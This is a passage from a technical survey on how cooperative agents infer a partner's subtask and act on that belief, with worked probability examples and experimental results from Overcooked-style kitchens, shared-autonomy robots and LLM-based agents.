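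In the same corridor, the partner now has CAPIR's 80% chance of keeping its subtask and 20% chance of switching. After it takes two steps to the left, the probability that it wants the tomato is 0.98. Before looking at the third action, the observer lowers this to 0.79 (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02), since the partner may have switched. The partner then steps right, which is about 17 times as likely if it wants the lettuce as if it wants the tomato, and the tomato's probability falls to 0.18.

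| Partner's action | P(tomato), no switching | P(tomato), 80/20 switching |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Left | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.02 |

A faster response also makes the observer more sensitive to slips. If the first step to the right was a mistake and the partner then continues left, the observer who allows for switching favours the wrong food for one time step before its probability for the tomato recovers to 0.89. The observer also loses confidence if the partner stands still after the two steps to the left. Its probability for the tomato drops from 0.98 to 0.79 and then to 0.67, although standing still is no evidence of a switch.

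The result depends heavily on the assumed switching rate. If the rate were 5% instead of 20%, the tomato's probability after one step back would be 0.49, and at 1% it would be 0.80. A designer would have to choose or estimate the rate for each game.

With k subtasks and |A| joint actions of the two players, one CAPIR update takes O(k² + k|A|) operations. The k² term comes from the switches between subtasks, and the k|A| term comes from computing the softmax over all joint actions for each subtask. Three ghosts and 16 pairs of moves give 9 + 48 = 57 basic operations, few enough to repeat on every turn of a game. Once there are more subtasks than joint actions, the k² term is the larger one. The restart rule has no switching step, but with two agents Bayesian Delegation still has k² allocations to update.

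The better rule depends on how subtasks end. In the grid kitchens, a subtask usually ends with a visible event, such as a whole tomato becoming a chopped one, so it is appropriate to restart the belief at that moment. CAPIR's rule can handle a shepherd who gives up on one ghost and chases another without any visible event. Goel and colleagues restart the belief when the partner completes a subtask and otherwise look back at most ten steps.

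### Partners who plan differently

All of these updates assume that the partner plans as the observer does. The observer solves the subtask itself and treats departures from its own solution as random noise. In CAPIR the assumption is stronger, because the dog expects the shepherd to choose each move by anticipating the dog's best reply. A shepherd who doesn't trust the dog to block an exit may move to block it, and the dog may infer that the shepherd is pursuing a different ghost. Goel and colleagues' agent predicts its partner's moves with its own controller because it has no access to the partner's.

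A partner may also be unable to do what the observer would do. The partners in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) include one that cannot pick up vegetables and another that cannot cut.

People also make plans that fail. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested how observers interpret such failures. In their first experiment, people watched an agent look for one of three coloured gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one scene, the agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second.

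Human observers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the agent opened the first door, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. For an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the probability of the red gem fell instead, because a good planner would not have wasted the key. The probability of the yellow gem rose because the agent could still reach it without a key.

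Alanqary and colleagues' own model assumes that the agent plans only a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The agent looks ahead a random number of steps, and its search sometimes follows an unpromising route. This model also recognised the red gem. Across 16 scenes, its probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people, higher than for any of the alternatives. It did slightly worse than simpler models in scenes where the agent only took a few false steps, which ordinary action noise explained better.

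The second experiment used lettered blocks and added mistaken goals. For example, an agent might stack "paer" when it means to spell "pear". People identified the intended word as soon as all its letters were in the stack, despite the wrong order. A Boltzmann observer can only treat such a mistake as a series of unlikely moves.

Alanqary and colleagues computed these beliefs with Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). It follows many possible partial plans at once and extends them only as the agent acts, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem in advance.

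Both experiments concern final goals that require some foresight. A single subtask, such as fetching a tomato from across the room, requires much less, so planning mistakes probably make it less difficult to infer. Planning mistakes matter more when a subtask has its own preconditions. A cook who sets off to serve a soup but has forgotten the dish will walk away from the dishes, and a Boltzmann observer will treat every step as evidence against serving.

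### The role of β

The rationality parameter β determines how much an observer learns from each action. In the corridor, one step to the left raises the probability of the tomato subtask from 0.50 to 0.75 if β is 0.5, to 0.95 if β is 1.3, and to 0.999 if β is 3.

Wang and colleagues chose 1.3 because it best fitted the judgments of people who watched two artificial cooks and guessed what they were doing. The value therefore reflects how much people infer from a cook's movements, not how reliably a human partner would choose the best action.

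β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the costs. If a designer doubled every cost and halved β, all the probabilities would stay the same, so a value from one kitchen cannot simply be reused in another. For the same reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that an observer cannot determine β from behaviour unless it knows the person's reward function for at least some of that behaviour. In a kitchen, a designer could get round this by asking a person to fetch the tomato and recording how directly they do it.

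Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied what happens when the assumed value is wrong. Their program inferred a person's reward function, not a subtask, but it used the same softmax rule. They proved three results that explain why it is worse to set β too high than too low:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of their choices, whatever value the program assumes.
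- The higher the assumed value, the more confident the program becomes.
- If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed value rises.

Suppose the partner in the corridor wants the tomato but steps right by mistake. The tomato's probability falls to 0.25 if β is 0.5, but to about 0.001 if β is 3.

Ghosal and colleagues also estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback on known reward functions. In simulations with very noisy feedback, this estimate gave much better results than a default value of 1 and nearly matched the results from the true value. When no good estimate is available, they advise underestimating β.

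An observer can instead treat β as unknown and infer it together with the partner's goal. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that move among pedestrians. In its example, a shopper may be heading for any of several items, and the shopper's β may be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. The robot keeps a probability for every combination of item and β. If the shopper stops to look at a phone, a low β becomes more likely, and the robot's predictions become less certain. The robot can update them 125 times a second with a graphics processor.

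Suppose the same three values of β start out equally likely in the corridor, and the partner steps left and then right. The probability that β is 1.5 falls from 33% to about 11%, because a reliable partner would seldom go back and forth. If the partner steps left again, the tomato's probability rises only to 0.68, compared with 0.95 for an observer who still assumes a β of 1.3. Inferring β makes the observer more cautious but does not explain why the partner's behaviour was hard to predict.

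Another safeguard limits how much any single action counts. The same survey describes a model in which a person follows the softmax rule 90% of the time and otherwise acts completely at random. In the corridor with β at 3, one step then gives evidence of about 26 to 1 instead of about 735 to 1.

A single rationality parameter may still not be enough. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses two, one for how well a person chooses a strategy and one for how well they carry it out. Such a model can represent a cook who chooses a poor route but walks it without hesitation.

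A partner's reliability can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still learning how much each action is worth, so their average error shrinks towards zero with experience. An observer who assumes constant reliability would treat a new cook's early detours as stronger evidence about their subtask than they are.

### Errors that repeat

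The product over time also assumes that the partner's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. Habits break this assumption. Suppose a cook always walks round a counter the long way, and each of the first three steps is 17 times as likely under another subtask than under the true one. The observer multiplies the three ratios and reaches odds of about 5,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong subtask, although all three steps come from one habit. If the cook takes the same route on the next trip, the observer makes the same mistake again.

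*Human irrationality* (2021) measured how much a wrong model of a person's errors can harm reward inference. The study simulated people with systematic failings, such as looking only a few steps ahead, and inferred their reward functions. The results were far less accurate when the program assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it had the right model of the failings.

Ghosal and colleagues, however, found that Boltzmann rationality was still useful for people with systematic biases if β was fitted to their behaviour. *Human irrationality* fixed β at 10, so the observer's overconfidence may explain some of the harm it found. A well-chosen β makes the observer less certain after a strange action, but it doesn't help the observer expect the same action next time.

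Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, proposed a way to learn such habits during a game. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A for four days, although route B is the shortest. If the goal is known, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, because the earlier choices don't affect the prediction.

Their solution is to apply the softmax rule to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

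P(policy) ∝ exp(β × the total reward the policy can be expected to earn)

Since a policy covers every state, it includes the person's habits. Good policies start with a higher probability, and each action the person takes raises the probability of the policies that fit it. After the person has taken route A for four days, most of the probability is on policies that take route A.

There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan represent them with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a string of random numbers and returns a probability for each action, and each string produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. Training requires the game's rules and reward, but no recordings of people. The most successful version of the method predicts a player's next action by generating thousands of games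 with these policies and training a second network to continue them. That network can infer a real player's habits from the game in progress.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann Policy Distribution on recordings of pairs of people playing three Overcooked-AI layouts. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor an agent trained by self-play predicted the players' actions better than chance in any layout. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution did almost as well as behaviour cloning trained on other people's games. When a player repeatedly made the same inefficient move in the same situation, it began to predict that move, while the Boltzmann rationality model kept predicting the efficient one.

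These results do not show that inverse planning fails for subtasks, because the Boltzmann model in this test predicted actions from the reward for the whole game and kept no belief about the player's current subtask. Leaving the pot to fetch a dish may be improbable under such a model but likely under one that includes fetching a dish as a subtask. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution has no list of subtasks either, so using it to infer them would require a separate distribution of policies for each one.

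Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cooperate with players drawn from each model, then paired them with a behaviour clone that stood in for a human. Agents trained with the Boltzmann Policy Distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the gain did not come from adapting to a partner's habits during the game. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

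*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposed a simpler way to represent systematic errors, which is to let β vary from state to state. For example, a cook might be reliable in open space but clumsy in a narrow gap. In a small simulated grid, the method seemed to recover the β values that had produced the behaviour, but Lerner did not run the planned comparison with the Boltzmann Policy Distribution on human Overcooked games.

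Later work has relied more on recorded behaviour. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) also uses a network that produces different players from different strings of numbers, but this network learns from recorded games between artificial agents or between people.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared several models of people building houses in a version of Minecraft. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people. The table shows how well four of the models predicted the actions of people building alone, and how much of a house each model completed in ten minutes. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took.

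| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, approximating Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The models based only on reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions poorly. The imitation model predicted best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The combined model, which looks ahead but favours moves a person would likely make, predicted almost as well and built at nearly the human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it to train their assistant.

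An observer that infers subtasks could use a combined model in the same way, with recordings of people used to correct the planner's predictions for each subtask. Unlike Bayesian Delegation and the Boltzmann Policy Distribution, this approach requires collecting those recordings.

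## Choosing one's own action from the belief

A cook who is 70% sure that the other cook is going for the tomato still has to decide what to do. Fetching the lettuce saves time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, both cooks end up at the lettuce. The cook could act on the guess, wait for a clearer sign, or do something useful in either case, such as getting out a plate. A cook who has already started on the lettuce also has to decide whether to continue when the other cook turns towards it.

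### How Bayesian Delegation chooses

At each time step, an agent using Bayesian Delegation picks the most probable task allocation and takes on its own subtask in that allocation. It acts the same way whether the allocation's probability is 95% or, as can happen with four candidates, only 26%.

Choosing a whole allocation helps the cooks coordinate. If they have similar beliefs, they pick the same allocation, so one goes for the tomato and the other for the lettuce. This is less reliable at the start of a game, when two allocations that only swap the cooks' subtasks may be almost equally likely. Small differences between the cooks' planners can then lead them to pick different allocations, and both may head for the tomato. These movements raise the probability they assign to sharing the tomato, and if they settle on that allocation, they leave the lettuce until later.

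The agent's next action depends on whether the allocation gives the cooks different subtasks or the same one. Suppose A is to chop the lettuce and B the tomato. A first predicts B's route to the tomato by planning it as though everyone else will stand still. Wang and colleagues call this a level-0 model, because the imagined B takes no account of what anyone else might do. A then treats B's predicted movements as fixed and plans its own best route around them. If B is about to come through a narrow gap, A may get through sooner by waiting beside it for a step than by walking in and blocking them both.

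But the real B runs the same algorithm and expects A to keep moving regardless, so both cooks may wait for each other. Reasoning one level deeper would not solve this, since each would then expect the other to wait and both would step forward. A difference in their positions, or the randomness in their planners, has to break the tie.

If the allocation gives both cooks the same subtask, A imagines a single planner that controls them both. Each cook has five possible moves, so this planner chooses among 25 pairs of moves at each step. A works out the best joint plan and carries out its own half. When A has the tomatoes, B has the knife and a counter separates them, the best joint plan is for A to put a tomato on the counter and B to pick it up.

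B makes the same calculation separately, and Wang and colleagues note that the two halves of the plan may not match. If two spots on the counter are equally good, A may put the tomato on one while B waits at the other. The mismatch is usually small, because both cooks replan at every time step and B can see where A put the tomato.

The imagined planner is also why an agent cannot tell when its part of a joint subtask is over. Once A has put the tomato on the counter, A cannot speed up the chopping, and since moving is penalized slightly more than waiting, the plan with the lowest penalty has A stand still. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without this limitation could also prepare for later subtasks before their preconditions are met, for example by walking to the plates while its partner is still chopping.

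When an agent has no possible subtask, it moves at random to avoid blocking others indefinitely. This made no difference to Bayesian Delegation, but it greatly improved the simpler agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

### The planner

Bayesian Delegation computes its plans and Q-values with bounded real-time dynamic programming. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) presents this algorithm for problems with too many states to solve in full. Value iteration, which CAPIR uses, computes a value for every state. A planner that starts from the current state can skip most arrangements of cooks, plates and vegetables, because they never come up while a cook is fetching the next tomato.

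For each state it visits, the algorithm stores a lower and an upper bound on the cost of finishing the subtask. In the grid kitchens, the lower bound starts as the distance between the objects, ignoring counters. The upper bound starts as the length of the walk around the counters, which may be too high because passing an object across a counter can be quicker. If a tomato is four squares from the knife ignoring counters and eight squares walking around them, chopping it takes between four and eight moves.

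The algorithm then narrows the bounds by simulation:

1. It starts a run from the present state and always takes the action that looks cheapest according to the lower bounds.
2. If an action can have several outcomes, it favours likely ones whose bounds are still far apart, since it has most to learn there.
3. It ends the run when the bounds of the next states are, on average, close together.
4. It goes back through the states it visited, in reverse order, and updates their bounds.
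5. It repeats this until the two bounds for the starting state nearly meet.

Wang and colleagues stopped when the bounds were within 0.01 of each other, or after 100 runs.

The upper bound also keeps the agent from relying on an overly optimistic cost estimate. McMahan and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem that can be pictured as a stuck door. Pushing costs 10 and opens the door one time in ten. Waiting costs 1 and changes nothing. An optimistic lower bound on the cost of getting through is 10, the cost if the first push works. By that estimate, waiting once and then getting through costs 1 + 10 = 11, while pushing costs 10 plus a 90% chance of another 10, or 19. An agent that chooses actions by the lower bound therefore waits, and because waiting changes nothing, it waits forever.

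The true average cost of pushing until the door opens is 100. With 100 as the upper bound, the estimated cost is 101 for waiting and 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 for pushing, so the agent pushes. McMahan and colleagues proved that if an agent follows suitable upper bounds, its average cost will be no more than the bound for its starting state, even if it stops planning early.

Wang and colleagues chose this planner because it suits small spatial problems. Other planners would also work, because the inference does not depend on this one.

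### Four ways to act on a belief

Bayesian Delegation acts on the likeliest explanation and disregards the rest. CAPIR uses the whole belief. For each action, the dog multiplies the Q-value under each ghost by the probability that the shepherd wants that ghost, and adds up the results:

value of an action = the sum, over all subtasks, of P(subtask) × Q(action, given that subtask)

The dog then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it has three options and gives the ghosts the probabilities below. The other numbers are each option's Q-values.

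| Shepherd's target | Probability | Go left | Go right | Hold the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost A | 40% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ghost B | 35% | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Ghost C | 25% | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A dog that acts on the most likely subtask goes left because ghost A is the most likely target, even though there is a 60% chance it will be no help there. CAPIR's dog stays at the junction, which is a good option whichever ghost the partner is chasing, though never the best one.

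A dog could also choose the action most likely to be best. Going left is best with 40% probability and going right with 60%, so this dog goes right. With this rule, the dog takes into account that ghosts B and C require the same response, but not how bad a mistake would be, so it never considers the junction.

Weighting by Q-values does take into account how much reward a mistake would lose, so it also depends on the scale of the rewards. If ghost A were worth ten times as many points as the others, the dog would go left even if A were an unlikely target. A designer who wants the dog to help with whatever the shepherd is doing must give the subtasks comparable rewards.

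A more serious weakness is that each Q-value assumes the dog will know the right ghost from the next step on. Suppose only two ghosts are left, each equally likely to be the shepherd's target, and the shepherd is standing still. Helping with the right ghost is worth 10 points and committing to the wrong one is worth nothing. The dog can also wait, which loses half a point, or walk into the shepherd's path, which loses one point but makes the shepherd turn towards the target. The weighted values are 5 for committing, 9.5 for waiting and 9 for walking into the path. The dog therefore waits, but it learns nothing from a shepherd who is standing still, so it faces the same choice at the next step.

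Planning over future beliefs avoids this problem. The agent treats its belief as part of the state, alongside everyone's positions, and predicts how each action will change that belief. Waiting leaves the belief at 50% for each ghost, so it only postpones the decision. The dog therefore walks into the shepherd's path, which resolves the question for one point. *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, presented an early planner of this kind for game sidekicks, which can take actions that reveal the player's intentions or hedge against uncertainty about them.

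The best action is hard to compute exactly. A belief over three ghosts can take infinitely many values, so an agent cannot tabulate the best action for each, and it must also consider what it might see after every action. Researchers therefore often use weighted Q-values as an approximation, under the names QMDP and hindsight optimisation.

### Hedging with people

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this approximation with people steering a robot arm. The robot had to work out which object a person was reaching for and help the arm get there. It can sometimes assist before it knows the goal. When the hand is further back from two objects, moving forward helps with either, but when it is directly between them, no movement helps with both.

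One study compared a robot that weighted its options with one that first predicted the goal and helped only once its confidence was high enough. People guided a fork to one of three pieces of food. The robot that predicted first took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that confidence and helped only 31% of the time. People were more likely to get the piece they wanted with the robot that weighted its options, and they preferred it.

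In an easier task, ten people picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the weighting robot and used the joystick less. But they felt more in control with the cautious one and if anything preferred it, though that preference was not statistically significant. One person disliked feeling that the weighting robot "has a mind of its own". Some users pushed against its movements because it was approaching the object by a route they didn't want.

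A third test was more like the example of the two cooks. A person wrapped boxes while the robot stamped others, so each had to avoid the box the other was using. People spent less time idle or colliding with the arm when they worked with the weighting robot. Results for total completion time were mixed, because the cautious robot could use a better motion planner once it had settled on a single goal.

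These results favour hedging over waiting for confidence, but they don't show that hedging beats Bayesian Delegation's rule, which acts on its best guess from the first step. Javdani and colleagues also assumed that the person's goal didn't change. They count it as an advantage that their robot never works against its user to gather information, and someone using it to eat may not want it to test their intentions.

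### When a good policy hardly needs the inference

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) compares all four rules in the same task. An agent and a simulated human share a maze of 64 squares with nine subtasks, each of which is to reach a marked square. Either can complete any subtask. Each completed subtask earns 100 points, and each step loses 2.

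The simulated human takes the best step towards its current target 90% of the time and otherwise moves at random. When it needs a new target, it chooses sensibly half the time and otherwise picks a remaining square at random. The agent uses inverse planning to update its belief about the target from the human's moves. After the human completes a subtask, the agent simulates where the human would sensibly go next and uses the results as its new prior, mixed with a uniform distribution to allow for random choices.

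Lin and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error to plan over future beliefs. Its input is a list of 22 numbers: four coordinates for the two players, nine markers for which subtasks are complete, and the nine probabilities in the belief, which the agent computes with an explicit model. It outputs a Q-value for each of the agent's four moves. The model of the human generated all the practice games, so training required no recordings of people.

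They averaged the scores over 200 trials with random starting positions. They also ran each rule with the human's true subtask in place of the belief, and with a belief that always gave every subtask the same probability.

| Rule | True subtask | Inferred belief | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over future beliefs | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Likeliest best action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
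| Belief-weighted Q-values | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |
| Likeliest subtask | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

Inference adds 8.7 points to the score of an agent that acts on the most likely subtask, and knowing the human's actual subtask would add another 5.6. The agent that plans over future beliefs gains 1.8 points from inference, less than the penalty for a single step, and would gain another 0.9 from knowing the actual subtask. Even without any information about the human's subtask, this agent scores higher than every simpler rule does when given the correct subtask. Replacing the simplest rule with the trained policy, without any inference, adds 19 points, about twice as much as adding inference to the simplest rule.

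The trained policy probably does well because it accounts for more than the current subtask. An agent that knows the human is heading for the top left corner must still choose which of the other eight squares to visit, and in what order, while the human keeps taking some of them. The policy learned from many complete games how such a division of labour tends to turn out. Its inputs also include the human's position and the remaining squares, which already suggest where the human will go.

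A wrong guess also does little harm in this task. Neither player needs the other, and the agent loses only a few steps walking to a square the human has just taken. In a kitchen where one cook has the knife and the other has the tomatoes, a wrong guess can stop the work, so inference may well be more useful there. Lin and colleagues also tested the policy with the same kind of simulated human that it had trained with. The policy's built-in expectations would be less useful with a real person who chose targets differently. That difference could make evidence about the current subtask more valuable, or it could mislead the policy.

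The differences are small compared with the 900 points available, and Lin and colleagues published these averages without margins of error. The first column gives a rough idea of the noise, because the three simpler rules should choose the same actions when the agent knows the subtask for certain, yet their scores differ by up to half a point. By that standard, the trained policy's lead of 7 to 12 points over the simpler rules looks real, but the gain of 0.9 points from knowing the true subtask might not be.

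Weighting the Q-values scored 764.52 points, barely more than the 763.13 from acting on the most likely subtask. When Lin and colleagues made only 55% of moves go in the intended direction, weighting scored slightly less (609.83 against 613.21). This may be because a maze with scattered targets has few places like the dog's junction that are useful whatever the partner does. With the less reliable moves, the trained policy's lead over acting on the most likely subtask grew from 12 points to 26.

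### When to abandon a subtask

An agent that chooses again at every time step can drop its subtask as soon as its belief changes. But it can also switch back and forth if two allocations keep alternating as the most probable. Choosing again also takes time, especially if a large language model does the planning.

BayesBeliefAgent, which Goel and colleagues presented in August 2026, commits to its choices for longer. In Burrito, a language model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) picks a high-level action, such as fetching rice, and a simple controller carries it out. The model normally chooses again only when the action is complete, has become impossible or has run for 30 steps. The partner may start on something else before then, so the agent needs a rule for when to interrupt its current action.

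To get its prior, the agent adds one to its count of the partner's completed subtasks for each of the six roles, so that nothing starts at zero:

prior P(subtask) = (times completed + 1) / (total completed + 6)

If the partner has prepared rice three times and served once, the prior probability is 40% for preparing rice, 20% for serving and 10% for each of the other four subtasks. The agent then updates this prior with the partner's most recent actions, up to ten of them. It gives less weight to putting things down and passing them, because these actions fit several subtasks, and it ignores standing still and fighting fires.

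Before each update, the agent checks how probable the partner's latest action is under the subtask it currently considers most likely. If that probability is below 4%, the agent registers a contradiction. The check comes first because the update can change which subtask is most likely. Suppose the agent assigns 90% to preparing rice and 10% to washing plates, and the partner picks up a dirty plate, which has a probability of 2% under preparing rice and 80% under washing plates. After the update, washing plates is the most likely subtask at 82%, so an agent that checked only then would miss the contradiction.

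One odd action may be a slip, so a contradiction leads to an interruption only if four further conditions hold:

- The favourite has stayed the same for three updates.
- Its probability is at least 65%.
- The agent is in the middle of a subtask.
- At least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

The language model then receives the updated belief and suggestions for complementary work. It chooses its next action, which may be the same as its last.

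In the published formula, the 4% threshold applies to the product of the probabilities of all recent actions. Ten unremarkable actions with a probability of 70% each have a product of 2.8%, so they would count as a contradiction. The agent rarely interrupted itself in the experiments, so the probabilities were presumably close to 100% when its estimate was right.

The rule detects changes in the partner's behaviour, not conflicts with the agent's own. If both cooks start preparing rice and the agent correctly believes that its partner is doing so, every step the partner takes confirms the belief, so nothing interrupts the agent's duplicate work until its current action ends. If the partner instead switches from meat to plates while the agent is boiling rice, the agent may stop to reconsider even though both cooks still need the rice.

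### The gap between knowing and acting

Goel and colleagues designed this rule to reduce the "belief-action gap", the share of decisions in which an agent correctly identifies its partner's subtask but takes an action that doesn't complement it. They tested the agent with 12 artificial partners in three groups. Partners in group 1 had different preferences about plating and washing up, those in group 2 about chopping and cooking rice, and those in group 3 about fetching mushrooms and rice. Each group played in an open kitchen, a ring-shaped kitchen and the Forced Coordination layout, with five games per partner.

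They compared it with ProAgent, an earlier agent that also plans with a language model but doesn't interrupt a subtask in response to its partner's actions.

| | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's subtask correct: BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Partner's subtask correct: ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap: BayesBeliefAgent | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
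| Belief-action gap: ProAgent | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent were about equally good at recognising the partner's subtask, but in the open kitchen BayesBeliefAgent's gap was half of ProAgent's, and it duplicated its partner's work half as often (0.15 against 0.30). Within three steps of a contradiction, BayesBeliefAgent was doing something complementary 66% of the time, compared with 39% for ProAgent.

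The comparison may be with a version of Goel and colleagues' agent that cannot interrupt itself, rather than with ProAgent. The caption of their detailed results names that version, and in every setting the difference in the gap is identical to the one they report between it and their full agent. If the comparison is with that version, near-equal accuracy is expected because both versions use the same inference, but the comparison would still isolate the effect of the interruptions.

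Goel and colleagues also define the gap in two ways, as a share of all decisions and as a share of decisions where the agent's estimate is correct. In the open kitchen, a gap of 0.20 means the agent wastes about a quarter of its correct estimates under the first definition and a fifth under the second.

A fixed table lists which subtasks count as complementary, regardless of the state of the kitchen. If the partner is preparing rice, the complementary subtasks are preparing meat or mushrooms, handling plates and assembling a burrito, but not serving one. An agent that delivers a finished burrito at that moment therefore adds to the gap, even though the team needs that delivery.

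### Scores with and without interruptions

Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. One version interrupts itself but does not show the language model the belief. Another shows the belief but never interrupts itself, and a third does neither. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Kitchen and partners | Full agent | Interruptions only | Belief shown only | Neither |
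|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, group 1 | 1533 ± 410 | 1405 ± 430 | 1190 ± 455 | 1080 ± 470 |
| Open, group 2 | 337 ± 270 | 305 ± 250 | 263 ± 152 | 274 ± 290 |
| Open, group 3 | 1420 ± 390 | 1325 ± 420 | 1110 ± 440 | 1015 ± 465 |
| Ring, group 1 | 663 ± 468 | 610 ± 430 | 566 ± 348 | 212 ± 206 |
| Ring, group 2 | 231 ± 232 | 225 ± 215 | 264 ± 218 | 215 ± 227 |
| Ring, group 3 | 506 ± 161 | 475 ± 185 | 439 ± 177 | 607 ± 582 |

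In most rows, interrupting without showing the belief works better than showing the belief without interrupting. This supports the view that a belief is more useful for deciding when to think again than as extra text for the language model. But scores vary so much from game to game that few of the differences are reliable. The full agent beat the version without interruptions by a clear margin only in the open kitchen, with group 1 (by 343 points, 95% confidence interval 75 to 601) and group 3 (by 310 points, 42 to 566).

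With group 2 in the ring, the version without interruptions had the higher average, and with group 3 the version without any belief did. In Forced Coordination, every version averaged 18 points or fewer, and interruptions had no reliable effect on either the score or the gap. Goel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model's planning. Replanning at the right time helps little if the new plan is no better than the old one. Agents trained by reinforcement learning outscored BayesBeliefAgent in most settings.

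The clearest advantage is in how seldom the agent needs to interrupt itself. Goel and colleagues replaced the contradiction test with three other triggers: interrupting every ten steps, interrupting whenever the partner completes a subtask or holds a relevant item, and asking a second language model whether to interrupt. With group 1 in the open kitchen, the results were:

| Trigger | Interruptions per game | Average score |
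|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 2.0 | 1533 |
| Every ten steps | 43 | 1490 |
| Partner completes a subtask or holds an item | 169 | 1510 |
| Second language model | 119 | 1480 |

These counts don't include the routine choices after an action ends. A game lasts 2,400 steps and an action lasts at most about 30, so the language model makes at least 80 choices per game in any case. The contradiction test therefore avoids most of the extra calls, but not most of the calls overall.

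In six of the nine settings, another trigger scored higher than the contradiction test. The largest difference was with group 2 in the open kitchen, where interrupting every ten steps earned 515 points, compared with 337 for the contradiction test. But no other trigger did better consistently, and the scores vary enough that most of these differences could be due to chance.

The large effect of so few interruptions is also hard to explain. With group 1 in the open kitchen, two interruptions per game lowered the gap from 0.43 to 0.17. If the language model makes about 80 choices, about 20 of them must have changed from unhelpful to complementary. An early interruption may set the pair on a better routine for the rest of the game, but Goel and colleagues do not trace how this happens. When they raised the required confidence from 65% to 75%, the agent interrupted itself less than once per game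 and still averaged 1,460 points, compared with 1,190 without interruptions.

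## Experiments with agents that infer subtasks

An agent that infers its partner's subtask may do well for reasons other than that inference. Bayesian Delegation also starts from a sensible prior, can plan joint subtasks and has a capable planner, and any of these could explain why its agents finish a salad quickly. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the full algorithm with four simpler agents that have the same list of subtasks and the same planner.

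### Five kinds of cook

Uniform Priors gives every possible task allocation the same starting probability, then learns from the cooks' actions. Fixed Beliefs uses Bayesian Delegation's prior but does not update it based on actions. Divide and Conquer rules out any allocation in which two cooks share a subtask. Greedy takes the subtask it can finish fastest and ignores what the other cooks are doing. The last column of the table shows how many possibilities each agent considers with two cooks and two subtasks.

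| Agent | Prior favours quick subtasks | Learns from actions | Joint subtasks | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Uniform Priors | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Fixed Beliefs | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| Divide and Conquer | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Greedy | no belief about others | no | no | 2 (its own subtask only) |

Each type of agent played all nine combinations of the three kitchens and three recipes 20 times, with different random seeds, for a total of 180 two-cook games per type. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with three cooks. All the cooks in a game were of the same type.

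Besides time steps, they measured the share of the recipe's subtasks that the cooks completed and the number of "shuffles". A shuffle is an action that undoes the one before it, such as stepping right after stepping left, or putting a plate back after picking it up.

| | Steps, two cooks | Subtasks completed | Shuffles | Steps, three cooks | Subtasks completed | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
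| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 | 34.5 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 | 56.8 | 91% | 5.0 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 | 41.3 | 92% | 1.6 |
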